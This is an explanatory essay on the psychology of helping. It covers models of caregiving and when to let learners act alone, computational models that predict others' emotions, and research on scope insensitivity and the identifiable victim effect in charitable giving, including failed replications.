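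Outside the laboratory, children who receive more intrusive help tend to be less motivated to finish difficult puzzles. That could partly be because parents step in more when a child gives up easily. *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood* (Leonard and Shachnai) lists the long-term effects of such help on persistence and achievement among its open questions.

Help can also affect how smart recipients seem to themselves and others. In a 1996 study by Rita Shell and Nancy Eisenberg, girls aged 6 to 11 felt less smart after an experimenter gave them unrequested help with paper folding. Jellie Sierksma (2023) found that children aged 7 to 12 thought people who received answers were less smart, and would learn less, than people who received hints. Yet when 7- to 9-year-olds helped peers with a quiz, they gave more hints to those who had done well before and more answers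 to those who had done badly, so the children who most needed practice got less of it.

The young helpers weren't necessarily careless, because someone who has little chance of using a hint may get more immediate benefit from the answer, just as the child with untied shoes gets more immediate benefit from a parent who ties them. Giving the answer could also be the best choice under the model of what to teach if the model counted only the current quiz.

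Teaching can also discourage exploration. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues found that preschoolers explored a toy less after an adult had deliberately shown them one thing it could do. The children may have reasoned that a helpful teacher would have mentioned anything else worth knowing. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) compared demonstrating with teaching through exploration and concluded that the two kinds of learning can go together.

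### Preparing someone to manage alone

Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, proposes a more general answer to the father's problem. Care, on this account, has two periods. In the first, the carer and learner are together, and in the second, the learner has to act alone. The best care is whatever maximises:

E[the learner's utility after the carer has gone]

The value of tying a child's shoes, teaching her to tie them or standing back then depends only on the skills, knowledge and circumstances she is left with. This can justify letting her take some risks. If falling off a low wall does her 2 units of harm now but reduces her chance of a later fall that would do 20 units from 40% to 10%, it prevents 6 units of later harm on average.

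The economics paper *Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning* (Lizzeri and Siniscalchi, 2006) had already modelled the trade-off between sheltering a child from the consequences of mistakes and letting the child learn from them. Kleiman-Weiner's account is broader because in it carers can also change the surroundings, reduce risks and make it safer to explore.

It is also much harder to compute. The carer has to predict how the learner will respond to every possible action, what they will learn from it, and how useful that will be for tasks that may be decades away. With only ten possible actions a day, there are 10³⁰ possible plans for a single month, even ignoring what the learner does. The carer also can't see exactly what the learner knows, so every plan has to allow for what the carer might find out along the way.

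Shachnai and colleagues could solve their take-over problem because the episode ends as soon as the child succeeds or the parent takes over, so they only had to track the number of failures. Their model also keeps the child's skill constant, so it includes learning only as a reward for success, not as something that makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

Since carers can't calculate the best plan, Kleiman-Weiner suggests approximations from machine learning. One is to order tasks so that each prepares the learner for the next. Another is to let the learner explore where mistakes do little damage. A third is *empowerment*, increasing the learner's ability to influence what happens to them without first deciding how they should use it.

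*Preparing a learner for an independent future* (Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether people follow the central idea. In its model, the carer plans how to change the learner's beliefs in ways that will be useful later. Participants preferred improving the learner's knowledge to finishing the present task efficiently, but only when that knowledge would be useful later. This matches what a carer should do in the shoe example, where spending five minutes on practice is worthwhile only if enough school days are left.

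The carer also has to decide when to leave. In the simulations in *Value Internalization* (2024), a carer rewards a learner for behaving correctly, and the learner gradually builds an internal model of those rewards. After the carer leaves, this model keeps the learner from losing what they have learned. More feedback makes the model more accurate, but it takes effort from the carer and delays the learner's independence. The learner is ready once the effort and delay from one more piece of feedback would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Nobody has yet tested whether real carers use this rule.

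Taken literally, the two-period account gives no weight to the time the carer and learner spend together. Most people would say that a nurse who comforts a dying patient is caring for them, even though the nurse isn't preparing them for independence. Kleiman-Weiner says that care for elderly people should focus on preserving their abilities, which covers many cases but not this one. The obvious fix is to give weight to the person's present utility as well as their future utility. Sundar and colleagues' description of care is closer to this, since it includes helping learners survive in the present.

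### What should a carer aim for?

A helper who wants to maximise someone's future utility must still decide what counts as good for them. In a symposium with colleagues, the developmental psychologist Gopnik distinguishes three aims of care. Carers may try to advance a person's objective interests, advance what that person believes to be in their interests, or support their autonomy by giving them enough resources to pursue their own goals.

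For example, a woman's father has high blood pressure and loves salty soup. She could cook him a low-salt version for his health, make the soup he wants, or rearrange the kitchen so he can cook for himself again. Her altruism weight, *w*, could be the same in all three cases, while *B*, the benefit she counts, differs. Suppose she cooks the low-salt soup, which takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 8 to his health but only 2 by his own estimate. With *B* = 8, her choice shows only that *w* is above 0.125, but with *B* = 2 it would show that *w* is above 0.5. If she is thinking of his health, an onlooker who uses his estimate may overestimate how much she cares.

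Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* that the aim of care often depends on who needs it. People may help an elderly parent do something they consider unwise, and may give a teenager the means to form new goals. Even parents of babies face this conflict between wants and needs when they decide whether to let a baby cry itself to sleep. Gopnik said in an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025) that it takes a lot of thought to work out whether people need what they want and, if they don't, whether to give them what they want or what they need.

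Autonomy also differs slightly from Kleiman-Weiner's goal. If the father learns to cook and then makes the salty soup every day, a carer who wanted him to be autonomous has succeeded. Under the two-period account, the carer's success depends on whether the father's utility means his health or his satisfaction, so the question that Gopnik raises remains unanswered.

### Stopping people for their own good

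Blocking someone's goal is sometimes the caring thing to do. In the maze model, a character who blocks another's goal counts as a hinderer, so a parent who takes a knife from a baby would too. Tompkins and Powell, in *Early Evaluations of Caregivers Who Help and Hinder Safe and Dangerous Goals* (2025), asked whether children make the same mistake.

They told 80 American four- and five-year-olds stories about a baby who wanted to play with a basket of either toys or sharp tools. The mother carried the baby towards the basket or away from it. Children rated what she did from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good):

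| What the mother did | Four-year-olds, at a museum | Four-year-olds, online | Five-year-olds, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the baby reach the toys | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
| Kept the baby from the toys | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Helped the baby reach the sharp tools | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Kept the baby from the sharp tools | 3.09 | 3.46 | 4.42 |

Even the four-year-olds condemned helping a baby reach something dangerous, so they weren't just judging whether the baby got what it wanted. They were less sure about the mother who protected her baby. At the museum, their average rating of her was not reliably above the midpoint of 2.5, while the five-year-olds clearly approved of her.

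The stories may have made protection harder to appreciate. Children could see the danger when the mother helped the baby reach the tools, but when she carried the baby away, they saw only a crying baby and had to imagine the injury she had prevented. Tompkins and Powell suggest that younger children may struggle to imagine that injury, or may give too much weight to the baby's distress.

Children were also less certain when nobody told them what was dangerous. Some decided for themselves that balloons were unsafe for babies, but on average those children gave no clear verdict on a mother who kept her baby away from balloons. Few children were in this group, particularly online, so there may be too little data to learn much from. The children may also have doubted their own judgment when a mother did something they didn't expect.

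Children sometimes act protectively themselves. Tompkins and Powell describe two studies by Alia Martin, Kristina Olson and a colleague. In the first, three-year-olds refused to hand adults things that didn't work and warned them about the problem. In the second, five-year-olds were asked for chocolate by another child, whom it would make feel sick. They gave fruit snacks instead when they could, but handed over the chocolate when the only alternative was carrots.

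This may be a failure to put the other child's health first, or it could come from weighing what the other child wants against what is good for them. Suppose the chocolate gives 8 units of pleasure and 6 of sickness, for a total of 2. Fruit snacks worth 6 are then a better choice, but carrots worth 1 are not. To find out whether five-year-olds make this trade-off, researchers could keep the snacks the same and make the sickness worse. If the chocolate caused 8 units of sickness, a child who weighs both would switch to the carrots.

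## How do people predict what others will feel?

A mother who carries her baby away from a basket of sharp tools has protected it, but the baby is still crying. To comfort it, she has to predict what will make it feel better. Much of the help adults give each other also depends on this kind of prediction. A friend can't undo a bereavement or a failed exam, and can often only try to change how the person feels.

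*Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* (Chen, Houlihan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a younger sibling who has just broken a favourite toy. You could buy the same toy again or give the child something of yours that they have shown an interest in. Either way the child ends up with a toy, so the choice depends on how you think the child will feel about each. *B* in the helping rule is then a change in someone's feelings, which you have to estimate before you act.

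*Affective cognition* is reasoning about what other people feel and why. Most models of it rely on *appraisal*, the idea that emotions depend on how a person evaluates an event in light of what they wanted and expected. Two students who fail the same exam may feel different if only one expected to pass. An observer who understands this can predict feelings without memorising how every possible event affects people.

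### Winning 60 dollars

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, studied these judgments with a simple gamble. A hundred adults watched stick figures spin wheels with three possible prizes, then rated each figure's happiness, disappointment and six other emotions from 1 to 9. The researchers tried seven features of the spin as predictors, and three were enough for most emotions:

- the amount won
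- the prediction error, which is the amount won minus the wheel's average prize (weighted by the chance of each prize)
- the size of that error, ignoring whether it was good or bad

For happiness, the fitted equation is:

happiness = 4.515 + 0.0386 × won + 0.0350 × error − 0.0177 × |error|

Suppose three players each win $60, on wheels with different expected values. The equations for happiness and disappointment give:

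| Expected value | Prediction error | Happiness | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | +20 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| $60 | 0 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| $80 | −20 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Getting $20 less than expected lowers happiness about three times as much as getting $20 more raises it. A player who expected $80 would have to win about $75 to seem as happy as a player who expected $40 and won $60.

If promises set expectations the way the wheels do, you will be happier with two evenings of help from a friend who promised one than from a friend who promised three. A helper who cared only about your feelings would therefore have a reason to promise less than they intended to give, even if that made it harder for you to plan. This is one argument against defining *B* entirely in terms of feelings.

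Observers also took near misses into account, but only slightly. In pooled data from 690 people, when someone got $60 after narrowly missing a $100 prize, the near miss reduced predicted happiness by about as much as losing $2.

People could also reason backward from emotions to prizes. Another 122 participants saw a player's emotions and judged how likely each prize was. Reversing the equations with Bayes' rule predicted their answers well, with a correlation of 0.81.

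### When the face doesn't fit

A helper can often see the person as well as knowing what happened to them. If a friend opens a letter offering her a job and frowns, the letter suggests that she is happy and the frown suggests that she isn't. Ong and colleagues combine the two cues like this:

P(emotion | outcome, face) ∝ P(emotion | outcome) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling, as with Bayes' rule. The division is needed because both judgments on the right already account for how common the emotion is, and multiplying them would count this twice.

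Suppose your friend is happy 60% of the time, and the letter alone would make you 80% sure that she is happy now:

| Her face | Chance she is happy, from her face alone | Chance she is happy, from her face and the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 60% | 80% |
| Slight frown | 30% | 53% |
| Deep frown | 5% | 12% |

A blank face tells you nothing new, so you should still be 80% sure. Without the division, it would raise your confidence to 86%.

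To test the formula, the researchers showed 465 people wheel outcomes, computer-generated faces, or both. They paired the faces with outcomes at random, so a player might scowl after a big win. The combined model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for a face-only model and 0.69 for an outcome-only model. When a positive cue conflicted with a negative one, people relied more on the positive one. The model explains this without a special rule, because people's ratings of positive cues varied less, which made those cues more informative.

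A further experiment replaced the faces with exclamations and revealed a weakness in the formula. When people knew only that a player had said "dang", they rated the player's happiness at 2.66 on average. When they knew only that a player had a particular large win, the average was 8.18. It rose to 8.75 when the same win came with "dang", probably because some participants took the word as delighted exaggeration. The formula can't account for this properly, because it assumes that an exclamation is evidence of the same emotion whatever has just happened.

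### Split or steal

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models a situation from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which players make decisions that affect each other's winnings, unlike the players at the wheel. Two players, Arthur and Bella, talk in front of an audience and then secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

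The table shows the results for a pot of $100,000. The last column lists emotions that observers expected Arthur to feel more strongly than if he had made the other choice and Bella's choice had stayed the same.

| Arthur | Bella | Arthur gets | Stronger emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | $50,000 | Relief, gratitude |
| Steals | Splits | $100,000 | Guilt |
| Splits | Steals | Nothing | Envy, contempt |
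| Steals | Steals | Nothing | Regret, guilt |

Money alone can't explain these predictions, since Arthur leaves with nothing in the last two cases. Observers also expected about as much joy from a player who split and took half the pot as from one who stole and took it all.

The model makes its predictions in three steps. First, it uses inverse planning to infer from Arthur's choice what he wanted and expected. He may care about money, about not getting more than Bella and about not getting less than her. He may also care what the audience will conclude about each of these preferences, so the model assumes he imagines an onlooker trying to infer them.

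Next, the model predicts how Arthur will appraise the result by calculating how far it satisfies each preference, how it compares with what he expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. If Arthur splits and Bella steals, he gets nothing. He would have had $50,000 if she had also split. If he had also stolen, he would still have had nothing, but so would she. He therefore has little financial reason to regret his choice, though he may still mind that it left him with less than Bella.

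The last step converts 19 of these appraisals into 20 emotions, using weights learned from the predictions of 554 observers. Envy, for example, is stronger when Arthur is further behind than he expected, or further behind than he would have been if Bella had split, so it depends on how much he minds being behind.

A further 1,512 people then predicted the emotions of 20 players, each with a photo and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". Other participants had rated what each player probably cared about, which gave the model its starting assumptions. Houlihan and colleagues measured agreement with a score that is 1 for a perfect match and falls if predictions are consistently too high or too low. They also removed parts of the model to see what mattered:

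| Version | Agreement on emotions overall | Agreement on how each player differs from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Removing the inference about preferences lowers the model's overall score only moderately, probably because much of the variation is between winners, who seem happy, and losers, who don't. But it almost eliminates the model's ability to tell individuals apart. That ability matters more for comforting someone, since a helper usually deals with one particular person. Even the full model scored only 0.44 on this measure, partly because observers disagreed about how the players differed.

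The money-only version is a less clean test of whether social preferences matter because it also left out comparisons with what might have happened and kept only two of the 19 appraisals. Those other omissions may explain some of the drop from 0.85 to 0.66.

The full model includes concern about fairness but has no altruism weight. If Bella were Arthur's daughter, he might be delighted to see her leave with $100,000. The model can predict that he would mind her lead less, but not that he would be pleased about her winnings.

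### Using the prediction to change how someone feels

Chen, Houlihan and colleagues used the same model to predict how people would try to produce a given emotion. Their 300 participants saw the result of a game and could change one player's choice, or leave both unchanged, to make a player feel more of a particular emotion. The model calculated how strongly the player would feel that emotion after each change, then used softmax to turn those strengths into probabilities of choosing each option. These probabilities correlated with people's choices at 0.86, compared with 0.46 for a version that considered only money.

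In a second experiment, 250 people designed whole games. The model again predicted the players' choices fairly well (0.78), but people almost always made the pot large, even for emotions that the model predicted would depend little on its size. They may have been following a simple rule that higher stakes make every feeling stronger.

### How children learn to do this

Children take some time to learn to account for expectations when they predict what someone will feel. In the experiments in *Young children and adults integrate past expectations and current outcomes to reason about others' emotions*, five-year-olds correctly judged how someone would feel after an unexpected outcome, but four-year-olds did so only if the experimenter told them what the person had expected. The younger children could evidently use an expectation once they knew it, so they probably had trouble working out what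 the person expected. UC Davis' *Not All Thoughts Are Created Equal* also reports that children explain the emotions they predict more by what happened than by what the person had been thinking.

*Infants' and children's emotion predictions following failed goals* tested a more basic expectation, that success feels good and failure feels bad. Infants aged 16 to 18 months showed some signs of expecting happiness after success, but didn't consistently expect a negative emotion after failure. Warneken and Tomasello found that children of about this age will hand a man a marker he can't reach. They may therefore understand that he needs the marker before they understand that he will be upset without it. But infants could also have an expectation that doesn't show up in their looking times.

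Children also have to learn which cues to trust. Stein and Pollak (2026), in *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning*, taught 180 children aged 5 to 10 two invented emotions, "binty" and "daxy", felt by an alien called Wiggle. One cue, such as whether Wiggle was at home or at school, predicted Wiggle's emotion every time, and four others predicted it 75% of the time. In the test, the perfect cue pointed to one emotion and three of the four less reliable cues pointed to the other.

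If the cues are independent, the four weaker ones favour the wrong emotion by 9 to 1, because three support it at 3 to 1 each and one opposes it at the same odds. But the perfect cue had been right on all 64 training trials. Someone who began with no idea how reliable it was should put the odds that it is right at about 65 to 1, and follow it. Children became more likely to follow it between the ages of five and eight. Younger children tended to spread their attention more widely. This is less efficient, but it could help them notice when a cue stops working, for example because a friend has learned to smile when she is sad.

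### Are the predictions right?

All of these models are meant to match what observers *think* people feel. Ong and colleagues split their participants into random halves, whose average ratings correlated at 0.94. This shows a widely shared theory of emotion, but the players were stick figures with no real feelings to compare it with. Houlihan and colleagues also say they didn't test whether their observers were accurate.

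Observers can agree with one another and still be wrong if they all make the same mistake. Suppose they predict that three people will rate their sadness at 5, 6 and 7 a week after a setback, but the people report 2, 3 and 4. The predictions correlate perfectly with the reports, yet each is 3 points too high. A model that copied the observers exactly would repeat the error.

People do seem to make errors of this kind. The evidence Houlihan and colleagues cite includes a 1998 paper by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues on people's tendency to overestimate how long their own feelings will last. They also cite evidence of accuracy, including a 2017 study by Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir, which found that people are good at predicting which emotions tend to follow which. Lay theories may therefore be better for predicting what someone will feel next than how long the feeling will last.

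Appraisals carry information about real feelings. A 2013 study by Klaus Scherer and Ben Meuleman used a statistical classifier to predict which of 14 emotions people reported feeling in 6,000 real events, based on ratings of 25 appraisals. The classifier was right 51% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. But a friend rarely has 25 ratings, and everyday events are much harder to describe in numbers than a wheel or a pot of money. Language models can read ordinary descriptions, but *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found that they relied mainly on outcomes and fairness and made little use of who was accountable.

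The size of a helper's prediction error can matter as much as its direction. Suppose a woman gives a friend's welfare a weight of *w* = 0.4 relative to her own. She thinks that visiting him will relieve 10 units of his distress and burden her by 3 units, so she goes, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 3. If he has mostly recovered and the visit relieves only 5 units, the trip wasn't worthwhile by her own weights. If she made the opposite mistake, she would stay home when he needed her. She could often avoid both mistakes easily by asking him how he is feeling.

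### Predicting, sharing and caring

A person can predict a feeling without wanting to improve it. In a study by Chen, Houlihan and colleagues, participants had to design games that produced guilt, envy and devastation as well as joy, and the same model predicted what they did. Someone with a negative *w* needs accurate predictions as much as a comforter does, in order to find the most hurtful remark.

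Sharing a feeling is different from inferring it. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* defines empathy as vicariously experiencing another person's emotional state, and theory of mind as inferring mental states, including emotions. Neither definition includes caring about the person, meaning a positive altruistic weight *w*.

Sharing and caring can look the same until there is a way out. Suppose a colleague has 10 units of distress, and comforting him would reduce it to 4 at a cost of 3 to the helper. Leaving the room costs 1. Anna cares about his distress with a weight of 0.6 but doesn't share it. Ben doesn't care, but he feels 60% of any distress that he can see:

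| | Value of comforting him | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 × 6 − 3 = 0.6 | −1 |
| Ben | 0.6 × 6 − 3 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 |

If the door is locked, Anna and Ben both comfort him, and a researcher would fit the same altruism weight to both. If it is open, Anna stays and Ben leaves.

The feelings people share also depend on who is suffering. Smith-Flores, Bonamy and Powell, in *Children's Reasoning About Empathy and Social Relationships*, note that relationships shape both empathy and *counter-empathy*, which is feeling the opposite of what another person feels, such as pleasure at a rival's failure. A person may therefore predict two losers' feelings equally well, yet wince when the loser is a friend and smile when the loser is an opponent.

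Caring about someone doesn't guarantee good predictions of what they will feel. A woman who throws a surprise party to cheer up a grieving friend may care about him as much as anyone does. If he wanted a quiet evening, the party makes him feel worse, and a higher *w* (the weight she gives his welfare) would only have made her more willing to organise it.

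## Why does giving not rise in step with the number of people in need?

A grieving friend is one person, and so is almost every recipient so far. Charity appeals and disasters involve many people at once. If a helper gives each of them the same altruism weight *w*, and each gains *B*, the value of helping all *N* of them is:

value = *N* × *w* × *B*

Someone who would give up 3 to spare one stranger some harm should therefore be willing to give up 300 to spare a hundred strangers, if they have that much to give. The amount people say they would give rises much more slowly, and sometimes doesn't rise at all. Researchers call this *scope insensitivity*.

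The best-known example followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based on surveys of what people would pay to protect nature, so it hired researchers to study whether such surveys were accurate. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta what they would pay to have covers put over waste-oil ponds, where migrating birds were landing and dying. Each shopper read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year:

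| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The answers varied so widely that the true difference between what people would pay for the smallest and largest programmes could be as much as $37. But someone who gives every bird the same weight and would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should value saving 200,000 at $8,000. In a second survey, shoppers offered no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small spills alone.

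Exxon stood to gain from this result, although one of the researchers writes that the company did not influence how they did the work. The payments were also hypothetical. In the oil-spill survey, 34% of people said they would pay $1,000 when asked about that amount, but only 3% named a sum that large when asked for their own figure. Neither answer seems to reflect a settled value.

### The same lives in a bigger disaster

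People also value saving a given number of lives less when more people are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students to imagine that a small country could send a water-purification plane to a camp of Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive, whether the camp held 11,000 refugees or 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one. They would have sent the plane to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large camp 59%.

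Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the senses. A candle seems to add less light to a bright room than to a dark one.

In another experiment, students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. For 65% of them, the number rose with the number of people the disease killed. Their median answers were:

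| Deaths each year | Lives the treatment must save | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% |

Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median answer was only 100. The students then saw three treatments side by side, which would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives. Only about 16% ranked them by the share of deaths each would prevent, so people pay more attention to the number of lives when they can compare the options directly.

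Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated this research with 4,799 people. The water plane result was replicated in both attempts, with camp size explaining 62% and 24% of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 55% originally. But in another experiment from the 1997 paper, in which students compared refugee programmes with transport and employment programmes, the result reversed in all three attempts. People now preferred to save 4,500 lives in the *larger* camp. Numbing therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

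### Formulas for valuing many lives

The simplest way to describe a value that rises too slowly is a power function:

value = *w* × *B* × *N*^*p*

With *p* = 1, this is the constant weight. With *p* = 0.5, helping a hundred times as many people is worth only ten times as much. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report an exponent of 0.32 in a study of how people judge war death tolls, which would make nine times as many deaths seem only twice as bad. When people saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so the exponent can't be a fixed property of how people value lives. The average payments for birds imply an exponent of about 0.02.

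A power function of the number saved can't explain the refugee camps, because the plane saves 1,500 people in either one. It can if people apply the function to the number who die:

value of a rescue = √(deaths without it) − √(deaths with it)

If everyone in the camp would otherwise die, saving 1,500 people is worth 7.4 in the small camp and 1.5 in the large one. This follows *prospect theory*, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and each further loss matters less than the one before.

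People may judge a rescue by the proportion of the group it saves. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, thought this was the main reason why people do so much for a single named victim. She is a group of one, so saving her saves 100% of the group.

Slovic, who worked on the refugee experiments, goes further in *Valuing life* (2024), suggesting that the value of saving lives may fall as numbers grow. There is no standard equation for this, but √*N* × e^(−*N*/5000) has the right shape, rising until *N* reaches 2,500 and then falling.

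The table compares these ideas, counting the rescue of one person out of one as 1:

| Account | Save 100 out of 100 | Save 10,000 out of 10,000 | Save 100 out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Square root of number saved | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Square root of deaths | 10 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Collapse at large numbers | 9.8 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Proportion saved | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

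Only the square root of deaths and the proportion rule make a rescue worth less when more people are in danger, as in the refugee camp experiment. That experiment also helps to separate the two rules, because some camps already had most of the clean water they needed and others had very little. Under the proportion rule, raising the large camp's supply from 93% to 95% of what it needs is worth the same as raising it from 5% to 7%. Under the square root of deaths, the first increase is worth about four times as much as the second. Students rated the plane as only slightly more beneficial when a camp already had most of its water (5.73 against 5.27). They may have used a rule somewhere between the two, or different students may have used different rules.

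None of these formulas explains where the curve comes from. In a model described by the British Academy, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Suppose someone remembers ten disasters, which killed 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 300 and 2,000 people. A disaster that kills 10 is worse than six of them, one that kills 100 is worse than eight, and one that kills 1,000 is worse than nine. The increase from 10 deaths to 100 therefore feels bigger than the increase from 100 to 1,000, because most disasters are small. The model also predicts that people in countries with frequent mass deaths will react differently from people in countries without them, a difference that a fixed exponent does not predict.

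### Does compassion fade with the second child?

*Compassion fade* is a drop in both feeling and giving as the number of people in need increases. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether it occurs with as few as two people in need. Swedish students read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both, and could give up to 70 crowns. When the money was imaginary, they offered an average of 37.7 crowns to one child and 26.3 to the two together. When it was real, they gave 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to the two together.

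The drop in real gifts is small and statistically significant only on a test that ignores the possibility of an increase. In another experiment, the same people saw both kinds of appeal and gave 24.9 crowns to one child and 23.4 to two.

Students also felt better about giving to one child, and Västfjäll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this feeling explains the larger gifts. In the experiment with real money, however, students rated their feelings after deciding what to give, so giving less may itself have made them feel less good. Researchers also disagree about why feelings would fade as the number of people in need grows. Emotion may simply fail to keep up with numbers, or people may hold it back because they expect a large group's suffering to overwhelm them.

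### The rise and fall of the identifiable victim

The *identifiable victim effect* is the reported tendency to give more to a specific person than to people known only by a description or a statistic. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether it depends on there being only one victim. They told 247 Israeli students that one sick child, or eight, would die unless a hospital soon raised 1,500,000 shekels for a drug. Some students learned nothing else about the children, and others saw their ages, names and pictures. The average offers, in shekels, were:

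| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the children raised offers only when there was one child. In a later experiment with real money, 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for the group of eight, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a study of giving. The students also reported more distress about the single child than about the group.

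The data showed signs of noise even then. In the first experiment, students who learned only the age of a single child offered 26 shekels, much less than those who learned nothing. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and with about 30 people in each group, quite large differences could arise by chance.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested whether teaching people that they tend to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones would make their giving more consistent. It did, but only because people gave less to identified victims. They gave no more to statistical victims, so total giving fell.

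In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving, which would account for about 0.25% of the variation in giving. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, or when the appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need. It was almost zero in the three largest studies, one of which had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

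Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same results and found signs that studies with positive findings were more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the average correlation fell to 0.002. They also ran a preregistered replication of the work by Small and colleagues. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of a database of replications, lists the replication as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

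Kogut and Ritov's result has also failed to replicate. In a preregistered replication, 1,835 Americans said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give to one sick child or eight. They offered about $3 either way, whether or not they saw names and pictures. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since many people offered all of it. Even so, the study detected offers about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller for children described as Russian than for children described as American, so it should also have detected an effect as large as the original one. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

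Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 people in total. Identifying a child affected people's feelings but did not increase what they said they would give. In one study, people offered less after reading a personal letter about a child with cancer than after reading a description of the hospital's work.

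The identifiable victim effect therefore looks very weak or absent, at least as a general rule about how much people give after reading an appeal. Identified victims may still help get people's attention. When a photograph of a drowned Syrian boy appeared in 2015, people who had taken little notice of the war's death toll suddenly seemed to care, though their concern soon faded. An experiment in which everyone has to read the appeal would miss this kind of effect.

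The failed replications do not refute scope insensitivity. The 1,835 Americans offered about as much to save eight children as to save one, although a constant weight on each child would make saving all eight worth eight times as much.

### Can this be reasonable?

A constant weight makes value proportional to the number of people *helped*, which can be very different from the number in need. A $10 mosquito net that protects two people does so whether a million others need nets or ten million do. The donor's *w* × *B* and the cost are the same in both cases, so the helping rule predicts the same gift. For most large appeals, a consistent small donor would therefore give no more when the disaster is larger.

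This defence works only if the donor's own effect stays the same, so it applies to some experiments better than others:

| Experiment | Donor's effect in the larger case | What people did | Does the defence work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child or two (Västfjäll and colleagues) | Same money, shared | Gave less for two | Only if half a gift is too little to help a child |
| Small or large camp (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues) | Same number of lives | Valued the rescue less in the large camp | No, because the ratings should be equal |
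| One child or eight (Kogut and Ritov) | Eight times as large | Gave less for eight, or the same in the replication | No |
| 2,000 or 200,000 birds (Desvousges and colleagues) | A hundred times as large | Offered about the same | No |

Kogut and Ritov's design is especially useful here because the same sum saves either one child or eight, and the hospital will save all of the children or none. A gift of 50 shekels is 1/30,000 of the money needed, so it pays for 1/30,000 of one rescue or 1/30,000 of eight. A donor might expect other people to give more readily to eight children, which would make the donor's own gift less likely to matter. But the gift would have to be only one-eighth as likely to matter to cancel out the advantage of saving eight children.

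Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered whether students had practical reasons to prefer the small camp. Scarce water might start a riot in a large, desperate camp, or disease might spread there again. Both dangers should be worst in a large camp with almost no water, but students rated the large camp lower by just as much when it already had most of the water it needed. Only one of the 54 students in the earlier experiment mentioned riots when asked to explain their choice.

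In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) distinguishes preferences between equally efficient projects from preferences for a less efficient one. Favouring the small camp is the first kind of preference, since 1,500 people survive either way. Giving more to save one child than to save eight is the second kind, which is harder to defend.

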